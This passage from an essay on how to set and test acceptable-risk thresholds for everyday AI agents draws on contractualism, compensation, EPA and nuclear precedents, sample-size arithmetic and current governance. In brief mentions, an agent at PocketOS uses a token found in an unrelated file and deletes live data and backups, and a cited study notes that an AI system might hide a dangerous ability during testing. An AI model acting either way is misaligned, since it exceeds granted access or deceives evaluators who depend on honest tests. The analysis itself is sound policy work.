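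The 100 known freelancers can therefore reject the agent, since losing 10,000 dollars is much worse than going without 10. In the random case, contractualists disagree about when to measure the objection. Those who measure it before the harm ("ex ante") would allow the release, because each outsider can object only to a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 10,000 dollars, an expected loss of 10 cents, while a ban would cost each user 10 dollars. Those who measure it after the harm ("ex post") would forbid the release, because someone will almost certainly have lost 10,000 dollars, and her objection outweighs any single user's.

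*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out and criticises Johann Frick's main argument for judging beforehand. In Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. A second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the first 8. A doctor who cared only about one child would choose the second, and could tell every child's parents that it was the better choice for their child. Judging afterwards favours the first, because about 1,000 children will die from the virus if every child gets the second.

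Rüger replies with a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at the one hostage behind ordinary glass, who will die, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but leave them slightly injured, lowering the value of each life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is behind the ordinary glass, you should save her under contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being behind the ordinary glass. The expected value of each hostage's life is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the one and 9.52 if the villain shoots at the 25, so judging beforehand favours the killing. Rüger sees no reason why opaque boxes should make that difference, which seems right.

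A developer could exploit the same feature. Suppose the developer knows that its agent destroys old files, but the developer never searches for their owners. As far as anyone knows, each outsider faces only a small risk, so the release is permitted if we judge it beforehand, even though it would have been forbidden if the developer had listed the owners. Frick defends acting without such information when getting it would be too burdensome, but that doesn't excuse skipping an easy search. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a stricter rule, under which we may discount an objection only for chance that exists in the world, not for our ignorance. The owners of old files would then keep their full objection. But most software faults have definite causes, so this rule might leave very few risks to discount.

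Other contractualists defend giving priority to known victims. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska argues that only actual people can have the kind of reasons that matter, so the position of someone we know exists should take priority over one that may turn out to be nobody's. This helps explain why the named freelancers seem to have a stronger case, but it doesn't show that an outsider whose name the developer could easily find should have a weaker case.

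Judging afterwards has the opposite fault of forbidding too much, because almost any useful activity will seriously injure somebody if it is repeated often enough. Endörfer limits the objection to foreseeable harms, which are those that at least one person will almost certainly suffer. But then whether a company passes the test depends on its size. If 1,000 small companies each served 1,000 users and exposed 10,000 outsiders, each company would have only about a 10 percent chance of harming anyone, but together they would harm about 100 people. A regulator would have to judge all the companies together, which fits Endörfer's view that the test applies to a type of conduct.

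James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they judge by actual outcomes, they struggle to justify most public policy, but if they judge only by expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views by counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with.

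The table gives the verdicts if nobody pays the losers.

| Test | 100 known losers | Ten million outsiders at random risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis, all dollars equal | Allow | Allow |
| Strict right not to be put at risk | Forbid | Forbid |
| Fischhoff's criterion | Forbid | Forbid, unless the risk is small enough to ignore |
| Hansson's fair exchange | Forbid | Allow if outsiders get a fair share of the benefits |
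| Hypothetical consent, judged by the average | Allow | Allow |
| Hypothetical consent, judged by the worst position | Forbid | Forbid |
| Contractualism, judged before the harm | Forbid | Allow |
| Contractualism, judged after the harm | Forbid | Forbid |

### When payment can replace consent

Most of this disagreement disappears if the users compensate the people harmed. One dollar from each user provides 10,000 dollars for each of the 100 people harmed, whether the developer knows their names in advance or finds out afterwards. That is full compensation by Nozick's definition if it leaves each of them no worse off than if the agent had never touched their files. Endörfer argues that contractualists who judge after the harm can then allow the activity, so their view isn't as strict as its critics think.

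It matters whether compensation goes to everyone exposed to a risk or only to those who are injured. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. In the example, ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay 500,000 dollars to everyone who is injured or 50 cents to everyone at risk. Before anyone is injured, both schemes have an expected value of 50 cents per person, so a theory based only on people's prospects before the harm gives no reason to prefer the first. But it would be callous to tell Jeb that 50 cents was adequate compensation for his arm.

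A defender of judging beforehand could answer that people are risk averse and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer replies that a large enough payment in advance, perhaps 10,000 dollars, would change their minds. Paying ten million people that much would cost 100 billion dollars, while compensating the ten or so people likely to be injured would cost about 5 million dollars. He thinks the cost could be spread so widely that nobody would have a strong objection. But it's hard to believe that nobody could reasonably refuse to fund a scheme that costs 20,000 times as much. This defence of judging beforehand seems better than Endörfer allows, at least when few people are likely to be hurt.

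A developer can compensate victims directly only if it can identify them. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five out of 1,000 people. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which five it caused. The third raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, which nobody can distinguish from ordinary variation. Identity fraud caused by an agent could easily be like the third chemical. If ten million people normally suffer 100,000 frauds a year, 100 more would go unnoticed. Unless the agent's records show whose documents it leaked, the developer can't pay the victims directly, although it could pay into a fund for everyone who suffers fraud.

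No payment can compensate someone for her own death. Endörfer would forbid activities that will foreseeably kill someone, unless they prevent equally serious harm to more people. Under this rule, ambulances may run red lights if this saves two lives for each person it kills, but not to deliver medicine for a cold. By the same reasoning, an agent whose mistakes sometimes kill people might be acceptable if it sends ambulances, but not if it saves shoppers 10 dollars.

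Many of the harms agents cause are worse than losing money but less serious than death. If an agent publishes someone's medical records or deletes their only photographs of a dead parent, money may help but can't restore what they lost. Hayenhjelm, in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of such harm if it exceeds what anyone could realistically repair. This suggests that a developer should check before release whether it could restore deleted files or replace stolen documents, and how many such cases it could handle at once.

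Some acts are wrong even if the victim is fully compensated. In Endörfer's example, someone aims a revolver with five bullets in its six chambers at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and pays for any injury. The stranger can still object to how the shooter treated him. An outsider could likewise object to an agent that reads her private messages to save its user a few minutes, even if she loses no money.

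Even full compensation can be unfair. The freelancers get their 10,000 dollars back, but none of the 9 million that the release creates. If the developer had needed their agreement, the freelancers could have bargained for a share. Fischhoff notes that people resent a deal when the other side could easily have paid more, or chose them because they were poor and would settle for less. He suggests that a regulator might demand a "poverty premium", meaning extra compensation for risks in poorer communities.

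People who are prevented from putting others at risk may also be owed compensation. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that Nozick would let a dominant protection agency, roughly a private police force, stop people from enforcing their own rights in ways that endanger others, but only if it compensates the people it stops. Similarly, if a regulator banned an AI agent to protect outsiders, a disabled user who depended on it might deserve help finding a replacement.

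### Who could speak for outsiders

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests starting a decision about risk by identifying who bears the risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. One person can have several of these roles. In the example, the developer decides and benefits, the users benefit, and the outsiders only bear the risk, so somebody needs to represent them.

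Elected bodies have the authority to consent to risks on other people's behalf, but 100 freelancers who bear a risk have little influence against a million users. Ten million outsiders could outvote the users, but if each outsider had only 10 cents at stake, few would follow the debate, and the developer would have a much stronger reason to lobby.

Regulators can study details that voters won't, but Fischhoff warns against letting professionals guess what the public wants. They meet the public irregularly and may report what they wish it wanted. He has similar doubts about campaigners and elected representatives as substitutes for ordinary citizens. He prefers panels of randomly chosen people who, like jurors, have time to consider the evidence.

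A random panel could still overlook the people who matter most. If organisers drew 50 people from the million users and 100 freelancers, the chance of including even one freelancer would be about 0.5 percent, so the panel would have to invite some freelancers to speak. When the harm falls at random, nobody knows in advance who will lose, but the panel could hear from people who have already lost work to a similar fault. They know what the loss is like but may exaggerate it if they expect payment, which is a reason to hear them without letting them veto the decision.

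One workable arrangement might be for a panel to decide what outsiders should get in return for different risks, and for a regulator to apply the panel's rules, starting with the people who bear the most risk or get the least benefit, as Fischhoff suggests. Public money could fund outsiders' own analysis, like the rival studies Shrader-Frechette recommends. Elected politicians would remain responsible for the result, since Fischhoff meant his analysis to inform the political process, not replace it. But agents send emails and edit files across borders, and outsiders in other countries have no vote where the developer is based, so the panel could include some of them.

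## How can a threshold be written down and tested?

Suppose a panel of citizens decides that outsiders may bear a small risk of losing files as long as they get something in return. A regulator can't apply that rule to an agent until someone chooses a level of risk, decides what to count, and works out how to tell whether the agent stays below that level. Regulators of chemicals, aircraft and nuclear power have done this for decades. AI companies started much more recently and have mostly considered catastrophic risks.

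### Choosing a level

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff and four colleagues compared expert judgement, extrapolation from past practice, and formal analysis as methods of deciding how safe is safe enough. They rated each method on seven criteria, including whether it is logically sound, practical and politically acceptable, and found that none did well on all seven.

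Expert judgement leaves the decision to people who know the system, guided by their training and their profession's standards. OpenAI's rule that Operator must ask before it buys anything looks like an expert judgement. The method is quick and uses knowledge that nobody has written down. But an engineer has no special insight into how much a stranger's privacy is worth compared with a user's time, and outsiders can't easily check an expert's unwritten reasoning.

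Extrapolation bases the threshold on risks that people already live with. Starr's method is one version, and another compares the radiation from a power station with natural background radiation. Extrapolation produces a number without much new research, but it assumes that the existing balance of risk and benefit is a good one, and a new technology may have no close equivalent to use as a reference.

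Formal analysis means listing the options, estimating the consequences of each and calculating which is best. Suppose a shopping agent makes a wrong, non-refundable $400 purchase once in every 5,000 purchases. A check costing 2 cents per purchase would cut the rate to 1 in 20,000, which saves 6 cents of expected loss per purchase ($400 × 0.00015). Adding a second check for 5 cents would cut the rate to 1 in 100,000, but would save only another 1.6 cents ($400 × 0.00004). Only the first check saves more than it costs, so the acceptable rate is 1 in 20,000. If the second check's cost fell to 1 cent, the acceptable rate would fall to 1 in 100,000, even though nobody's values had changed. Critics can see which figure to dispute, but somebody has to supply every figure, and a precise-looking result can hide how many were guesses.

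Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed several industries and found that most regulators seem to have copied thresholds from other industries or countries. Many set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so a regulator who copies must still choose which threshold to use. Shipping is an exception because its regulators did a cost-benefit analysis, but they took their ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation and measured the benefits by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of the benefits of AI agents, since the time an agent saves a subscriber may be worth far more than the subscription price.

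### Why one number won't do

In 1987, a federal court ruled on how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated vinyl chloride, a toxic gas. The court told the agency to decide what risk was acceptable on health grounds alone, and to consider costs only afterwards, when it added a margin of safety. EPA (1988) found this odd, because the court had mentioned driving as something few people consider unsafe, yet driving carried about a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of death. People accept that risk because cars are useful, but the court had told the agency not to consider usefulness when deciding what risk was acceptable.

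The agency then surveyed the risks Americans already faced, which ranged from 1 in 10, for the worst cases of natural radon gas in homes, to less than 1 in 10 million. Official limits and recommendations also varied widely. A radiation council recommended limiting the risk to the most exposed people to 3 in 1,000, while the Food and Drug Administration refused to allow animal feed additives that posed a risk above 1 in a million, a limit 3,000 times stricter. EPA concluded that "[n]o fixed risk level could be identified as acceptable in all cases".

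It gave two reasons. Risk estimates are not all comparable, because some come from accident records and others from models that rely on many assumptions. Acceptability also depends on factors other than probability, including how severe and reversible the harm is, whether people chose the risk, whether anyone compensates them, and what the alternatives are.

Fischhoff thought the finding was to the regulators' credit. He wrote that it would have been a serious indictment of the agencies if they had made the same demands of very different technologies. He compared two people living beside the same chemical plant, a worker who chose a cheap house near the gate to avoid a long commute and a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant opened. A fixed limit on individual risk applies equally to both, even though only the worker chose to live there.

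EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) combined several measures of risk, although three of the four approaches the agency had proposed relied on a single measure, such as one cancer case a year. The agency would normally presume a risk acceptable if a person breathing the highest concentration for 70 years had no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting cancer from it. It would also try to keep the risk below 1 in a million for as many people as possible, and consider the total number of cases and the quality of the evidence.

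This gave the agency a starting point and room for judgement. At plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, two industrial chemicals, the most exposed person had a risk of 2 in 100,000, and the whole industry would cause about one cancer case every 300 years. Stricter controls would have cost about 200,000 dollars a year and cut emissions by less than 1 percent, so EPA didn't require them.

### From one session to a million users

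A threshold also needs a unit. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm in each session, and a typical user has 500 sessions a year. Her chance of at least one serious incident in a year is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

With a million such users, the expected number of incidents per year is:

1,000,000 × 500 × 1/10,000 = 50,000

All three figures describe the same agent, but a developer would probably prefer to advertise the 1 in 10,000, and a newspaper would probably print the 50,000. A threshold that gives only the first figure leaves out how many people use the agent and how often.

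The calculation assumes every session is equally risky, which is unlikely. If all the danger falls on the tenth of users who let the agent work on live databases, their risk is 1 in 1,000 per session, or 39 percent a year. EPA dealt with a similar problem by estimating both the number of people at each level of risk and the risk to the most exposed person. An agent's developer could report a separate incident rate for each set of permissions.

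A poorly defined unit also invites manipulation. A developer that splits each session into ten shorter ones cuts the risk per session to about 1 in 100,000 without preventing any harm. EPA saw the same difficulty with factories, where one leaking pipe poses little risk but all the pipes in an industry may pose a lot. Koessler and colleagues describe how an American regulator adjusted for this when it replaced separate rocket-launch limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit for all three. It set the new limit at 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones.

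### What to limit

Expected harm is the most direct thing to limit, since it covers everything from a wrong seat to an emptied account in one unit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use it to compare AI companies' rules on cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

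One method is to compare the total harm with and without AI, then multiply the AI-related harm by a factor for how widely the model is available. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the company's servers, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. A similar factor could represent an agent's permissions, because the same model can do more damage if it has a bank password.

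The weak point of a limit on expected harm is its inputs. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world 500 billion dollars a year, with a plausible range from 100 billion to 1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only 16.6 billion. A rule that let an AI model increase cybercrime by 1 percent would allow 5 billion dollars of extra harm using the global estimate, but 166 million using the FBI figure. The researchers describe their other inputs as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. Even with perfect inputs, the limit would not account for who gets hurt, and a rare catastrophe would add little to the expected harm.

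A limit on each person's risk keeps a low average from hiding a high risk to some individuals. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The most exposed person may not be a user, though. In an office where 100 people's agents all edit one shared drive, each session might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining the drive. At 500 sessions a year, each person's own agent has a 0.5 percent chance of doing so. An archivist who uses no agent but keeps her life's work on the drive faces a 39 percent chance, because she is exposed to everyone's sessions. Individual limits also ignore the number of people exposed, so a developer could meet one and still harm thousands of people by attracting enough users.

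Limits on large accidents set a lower permitted probability for a bigger accident. The Dutch nuclear rules allow an accident that kills 10 × N people a yearly probability of at most:

10⁻⁵ ÷ N²

The highest allowed probability is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit 100 times lower, so the rule gives extra weight to deaths that happen together, which is disputed. A rule for agents could count the users harmed by a single fault, and might allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a fault that harms 10,000 people. But an agent that caused 50,000 separate incidents a year would pass, because no single fault would harm enough people to count.

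It makes sense to compare the agent with a person doing the same task, because the task will often get done either way. If an agent books the wrong hotel less often than its user does, banning it would lead to more wrong bookings. But the result depends on which person is chosen. Claude Code's automated permission check easily beat the testers in Anthropic's study, but it might not beat a programmer who reads everything. Comparing error rates also leaves out volume. A human assistant who makes one mistake in 100 bookings and handles 50 a year will make one mistake every two years on average, while an agent that makes one in 200 but handles 300 a year will make three in the same time. The comparison also takes a lot of data, since a researcher would need about 2,300 tasks from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that an agent's error rate is 1 percent when a person's is 2 percent.

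Koessler and colleagues raise two further problems with comparisons. Relative figures can mislead, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline can also move. If each company compares its model with a world that already contains its competitors' models, every company can justify reckless behavior by saying that the others will be reckless too. An agent's baseline could shift in the same way, from a careful person to a person using last year's agent.

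### Capability as a stand-in

For catastrophic risks, the large AI companies mostly set thresholds for capabilities. A capability threshold specifies a task, such as carrying out a cyberattack on a well-defended network without human help, and requires more safeguards once a model can do it. Testers can check what a model can do much more easily than they can estimate how many people it will hurt. But the harm also depends on how many attackers there are and how good the defences are, and a capability test doesn't measure either.

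Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first set a limit on risk, use it to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on capability tests for actual decisions. They also favour setting the limit early because a company with a finished model has a strong motive to find its risk acceptable, which is harder once it has committed to a limit. But the company then has a motive to lower its risk estimate instead. They suggest that outside assessors could help, or that separate people could estimate each step towards a disaster without seeing the final figure.

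Few companies have followed the advice about stating a risk limit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it is willing to accept. Many companies used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Some commitments also became weaker. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, but xAI left them out of the final version, which it released after its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

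These grades measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. They predate a major revision of Anthropic's policy in February 2026. The graders' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the policy that came third. These caveats don't explain why all 12 companies left their risk tolerance so vague.

Capability thresholds are also hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model adds expected harm on a severe scale. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting DeepMind's. Anthropic had dropped its cyberattack category in February without setting a threshold for it.

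### What carries over to everyday agents

Most of this work concerns events such as biological attacks, and little of it mentions everyday mistakes such as booking the wrong hotel. Anterola and colleagues take their benchmark of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from American state laws. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate, but leaves agents to a later version.

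Koessler and colleagues don't want companies to rely on risk thresholds yet because nobody can reliably estimate the risk of an event that has hardly ever happened. This objection, the main one to thresholds, is much weaker for everyday agents. They often book wrong rooms and overwrite files, so a developer could count these incidents. A limit on the incident rate is still too speculative for biological attacks, but it could work for shopping agents as soon as developers keep good records.

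Capability is a worse stand-in for everyday harm than for catastrophe, because skill at hacking makes a model more useful to a hacker, while skill at reading a booking page means fewer booking mistakes. But greater ability can make the remaining mistakes worse. The agent at PocketOS was resourceful enough to find a token in an unrelated file, and a less capable one might have given up and asked for help.

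Permissions are a better stand-in because they limit how much damage a mistake can do. The method Koessler and colleagues propose for capabilities would also work for permissions. Suppose a user is willing to lose an average of 10 dollars a year to her shopping agent's mistakes. She makes 200 purchases a year, and 1 in 2,000 goes wrong and can't be undone, so she can expect 0.1 such purchases a year. Her limit implies a cap of 100 dollars per purchase (10 ÷ 0.1). If the rate in later records is 1 in 500, the cap should fall to 25 dollars. A bank can enforce the cap without knowing anything about the model.

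The threshold has to apply to a specific combination of model, tools and permissions. If a developer tests an agent on calendars and then connects it to bank accounts, the test results don't show whether the product it sells meets the threshold. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that what an advanced AI system can do depends on how people prompt it and what they connect it to. Existing standards are mostly designed for AI systems with one narrow purpose, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

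### How many sessions are enough?

To test whether an agent does serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions, a developer can run many sessions and count the incidents. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no incidents in n sessions would be (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 sessions, so that many sessions without an incident would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit. The number of sessions needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. OpenAI's trial of Operator used 100 tasks, and even with no incidents, a trial of that size would rule out only rates above about 3 percent.

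An agent that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. If its true incident rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 sessions without an incident. To pass 95 percent of the time, it would have to be about 58 times safer than the limit requires. A longer test that allows some incidents is fairer. With 200,000 sessions and up to 12 incidents allowed, an agent at the limit would still pass less than 5 percent of the time, but one at half the limit would pass 79 percent.

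These figures hold only if the test sessions resemble real ones, and a test with many sessions can still cover few kinds of task. Suppose an agent always fails at one unusual kind of task, which makes up 1 in 10,000 real sessions. A developer that runs 300 tasks 100 times each will have its 30,000 sessions, but there is a 97 percent chance that none of the tasks is the unusual one. Attackers are even harder to represent in a test, because they look for whatever the developer missed and then use it repeatedly. Stelling and colleagues add that an AI system might hide a dangerous ability during testing.

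For very rare harms, counting is hopeless. American aviation rules say that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. A clean test would take 3 billion hours, or over 300,000 years with one aircraft. Engineers instead estimate how often the parts fail and calculate how often they will fail together. Suppose an agent attempts a destructive command in 1 in 1,000 sessions, an automated check misses 11 percent of such commands, and the backup fails 1 percent of the time. The chance of permanent loss is:

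0.001 × 0.11 × 0.01 ≈ 1 in 900,000 sessions

A developer would need about 2.7 million clean sessions to show this directly, but could estimate the three parts with a few thousand trials each. Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for what has already gone wrong. At PocketOS, an estimate that backups fail 1 percent of the time would have been far too low, because deleting the data was certain to delete the ordinary backups too.

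Some requirements need no probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues mention the safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". The equivalent for a coding agent might be that no single command can destroy both the data and every copy that the customer can restore. PocketOS did not meet this requirement, and an engineer could have discovered that in an afternoon.

### A threshold with several levels

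EPA's list of what makes a risk acceptable suggests that a threshold should vary with at least the severity of the harm, how easily people can reverse it, and who bears it. The table shows one way to do this, with invented limits that apply to each session.

| Harm | Example | Limit if only the user bears it | Limit if a third party bears it | Clean sessions needed to show the stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
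| Minor, and reversible within minutes | A file in the wrong folder | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Costly but repairable | A day's work to rebuild a document | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Serious and permanent | A leaked passport scan | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |

The limits for third parties are ten times stricter because these people haven't agreed to the risk and may get nothing in return. The factor of ten is a judgement about fairness, of the kind Fischhoff wanted citizens to make, and no study shows that it is the right one. A user who understands the danger could choose looser limits for harm to herself, but not for harm to others.

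Even the strictest limit would allow a popular agent to do a lot of harm. If a million users each ran 500 sessions a year, an agent at that limit would cause about 500 serious, permanent harms to third parties in that year. The table would therefore also need a cap on the yearly total and another on the number of people that one fault can harm.

A threshold like this gives developers more than one way to comply. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions lets a customer undo a loss that would otherwise be permanent, as long as somebody notices in time. A developer that can't make its model reliable enough for the bottom row may be able to move the harm up a row by adding an undo. Stelling and colleagues look for company policies that pair each level of danger with the strength of safeguard it requires. A similar rule for agents that can delete live data might require the undo to work in at least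 99 percent of trials.

### Loosening supervision in stages

Testers can't easily produce 30,000 realistic sessions, but a thousand users who each run 500 sessions a year would produce that many in about 22 days. If the agent is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, about three of those sessions will end in serious harm, so the developer needs some way to catch mistakes while it is still measuring how common they are.

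Supervision can loosen as evidence accumulates. Suppose a state runs a trial in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision after the system has made it, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

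In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it, but in the second, the physician can only correct it afterward. That is usually good enough for a cream that a patient can stop using, but the same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can do permanent damage with one dose. The trial restricts the system to a short list of mild treatments, which keeps most of its possible mistakes in the upper rows of the table.

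Samples of 100 and 500 patients are small. If the physicians found no serious errors among the first 100, they could be 95 percent confident only that the error rate was below 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, that limit would fall to 0.6 percent, which may be low enough for acne cream but is 60 times higher than 1 in 10,000. Physicians would then have to rely on the weekly sample to find any problems the first 500 patients didn't reveal, which may take time. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a week, 1 percent of them are wrong, and a physician checks 40. The sample will miss all four errors about two weeks out of three, but the chance of catching at least one within a month is about 81 percent.

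An agent that manages files could go through similar stages. It might start on copies, with a person approving each change, then work on real files with an undo period and a daily review, and finally with only spot checks. Developers should decide before each stage how many incidents would send the agent back to the previous one, because they will be tempted to explain away incidents afterwards. Each stage should also last long enough for slow harms to appear. A wrong charge shows up within days, but identity theft may go unnoticed for months, and by then the agent could have passed every stage.

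A record of 30,000 clean sessions applies only to the version of the agent that produced it. Starting again after every small update would slow releases so much that developers might put off fixing known faults. A sensible compromise would be to repeat the early stages quickly for minor updates and in full when the developer replaces the model or gives the agent access to something new. With a million users, 30,000 sessions take about half an hour, so a cautious release to 1 percent of users would produce that many in just over two days.

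## Who sets the thresholds now, and who pays when an agent does harm?

For everyday agents, the level of risk now depends mostly on the developer's default settings, the policies of the organisation that deploys the agent, and any settings the user changes. Governments have published guidance, but little of it binds the maker of an agent that books hotels. Courts and consumer-protection agencies usually get involved only after someone has suffered a loss. The prospect of having to pay for such losses is the main outside pressure on companies to be careful.

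### Defaults, contracts and blocked accounts

Developers set the first thresholds when they choose an agent's defaults, as Anthropic did when it let an automated check replace its users' approvals. Other developers leave nearly everything to the user. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, was released with few security controls and permissive default settings, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

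Vendors and the businesses that deploy their agents also negotiate over who will cover a loss. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, notes that these contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. The friend whose passport scan leaks hasn't signed any of these contracts, so he hasn't given up any claim, but nobody has promised to cover his loss.

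A website's owner can overrule both the developer and the user of an agent. Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to users' Amazon accounts, at their request, to browse and buy. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked it because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the users had. By June, the case was before an appeals court. If the ruling stands, large platforms could keep out agents that threaten their advertising revenue as well as those they consider dangerous.

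### One university's rules

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* is a detailed example of a deployer's policy. Staff must classify every AI system before deploying it, first by risk level. A low-risk system might only search and summarise data that isn't sensitive. A moderate-risk system can use tools in a limited way within a set workflow. A high-risk system can change sensitive records, work across the university's main systems without human oversight, or take actions that are hard to reverse. High-risk systems need human oversight, a yearly review and a tested way to shut them down.

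The second classification depends on where an agent acts and who is exposed to it.

| Category | Who receives its output | Examples | Main risk, according to Stanford | Safeguards include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Mainly the person using it | Claude, GitHub Copilot | Sensitive data leaves the university | A list of approved tools, training on data |
| Internal workflow | Departments and their staff | Sorting IT requests, screening job applications | Errors by an agent with wide permissions | Narrow permissions, human review, full logs |
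| External-facing | Applicants, patients, donors, the public | Admissions chatbots, patient triage | Damage to reputation, legal claims, regulators | Telling people it is AI, monitoring, a named person on call |

These rules work mainly through permissions and approvals, and contain no probabilities. Stanford wants a person to approve any action that contacts outsiders, spends money, deletes something or updates an official record. It also suggests pass-or-fail tests, such as "no external emails without approval". A team can check such a rule much faster than it can measure a low error rate, but the rule protects outsiders only if the person approving the emails reads them.

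The three categories are less useful for finding the people who bear the harm. Screening job applications counts as internal, although an applicant who is wrongly rejected loses the job. (The other classification does treat hiring as high-risk.) For agents that deal with the public, the main risks listed are risks to the university. But if a triage assistant wrongly sends a patient home, the harm to her could be much worse than the harm to the university's reputation. Organisations write risk policies partly to protect themselves, so they may treat her injury mainly as a possible lawsuit. A deployer that does this would have less reason to consider her injury at all if she had no legal claim.

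### Guidance for agents, laws for catastrophes

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 with an announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. IMDA lists factors that make mistakes more severe, such as access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse, and factors that make them more likely, such as complex tasks and exposure to untrusted websites. It advises organisations to build approval into the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. It expects tolerance for error to vary by field, with less for financial transactions than for meeting summaries, so each organisation still has to choose its own level.

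American guidance is also voluntary. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, outlines plans for industry guidelines, support for shared technical protocols and research on how agents prove their identity. A NIST blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), discusses agent identity. Identity matters to outsiders because they can't complain to an agent's owner without knowing who that is.

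The government's more urgent guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though deployers may use it too. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends ten practices, including monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting them down, and telling affected parties, the government and the public about incidents.

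Binding laws have a similar gap. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 target the developers of the most advanced models and mainly cover catastrophes. An agent could leak ten thousand passports without coming near the catastrophe benchmark that Anterola and colleagues took from such state laws.

The EU's AI Act covers more ordinary uses, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, an article for a training company, explains that deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. An agent that screens job applicants may fall into this class, while one that books hotels probably doesn't. As Stanford notes, the Act also has disclosure rules for AI that deals directly with the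 public.

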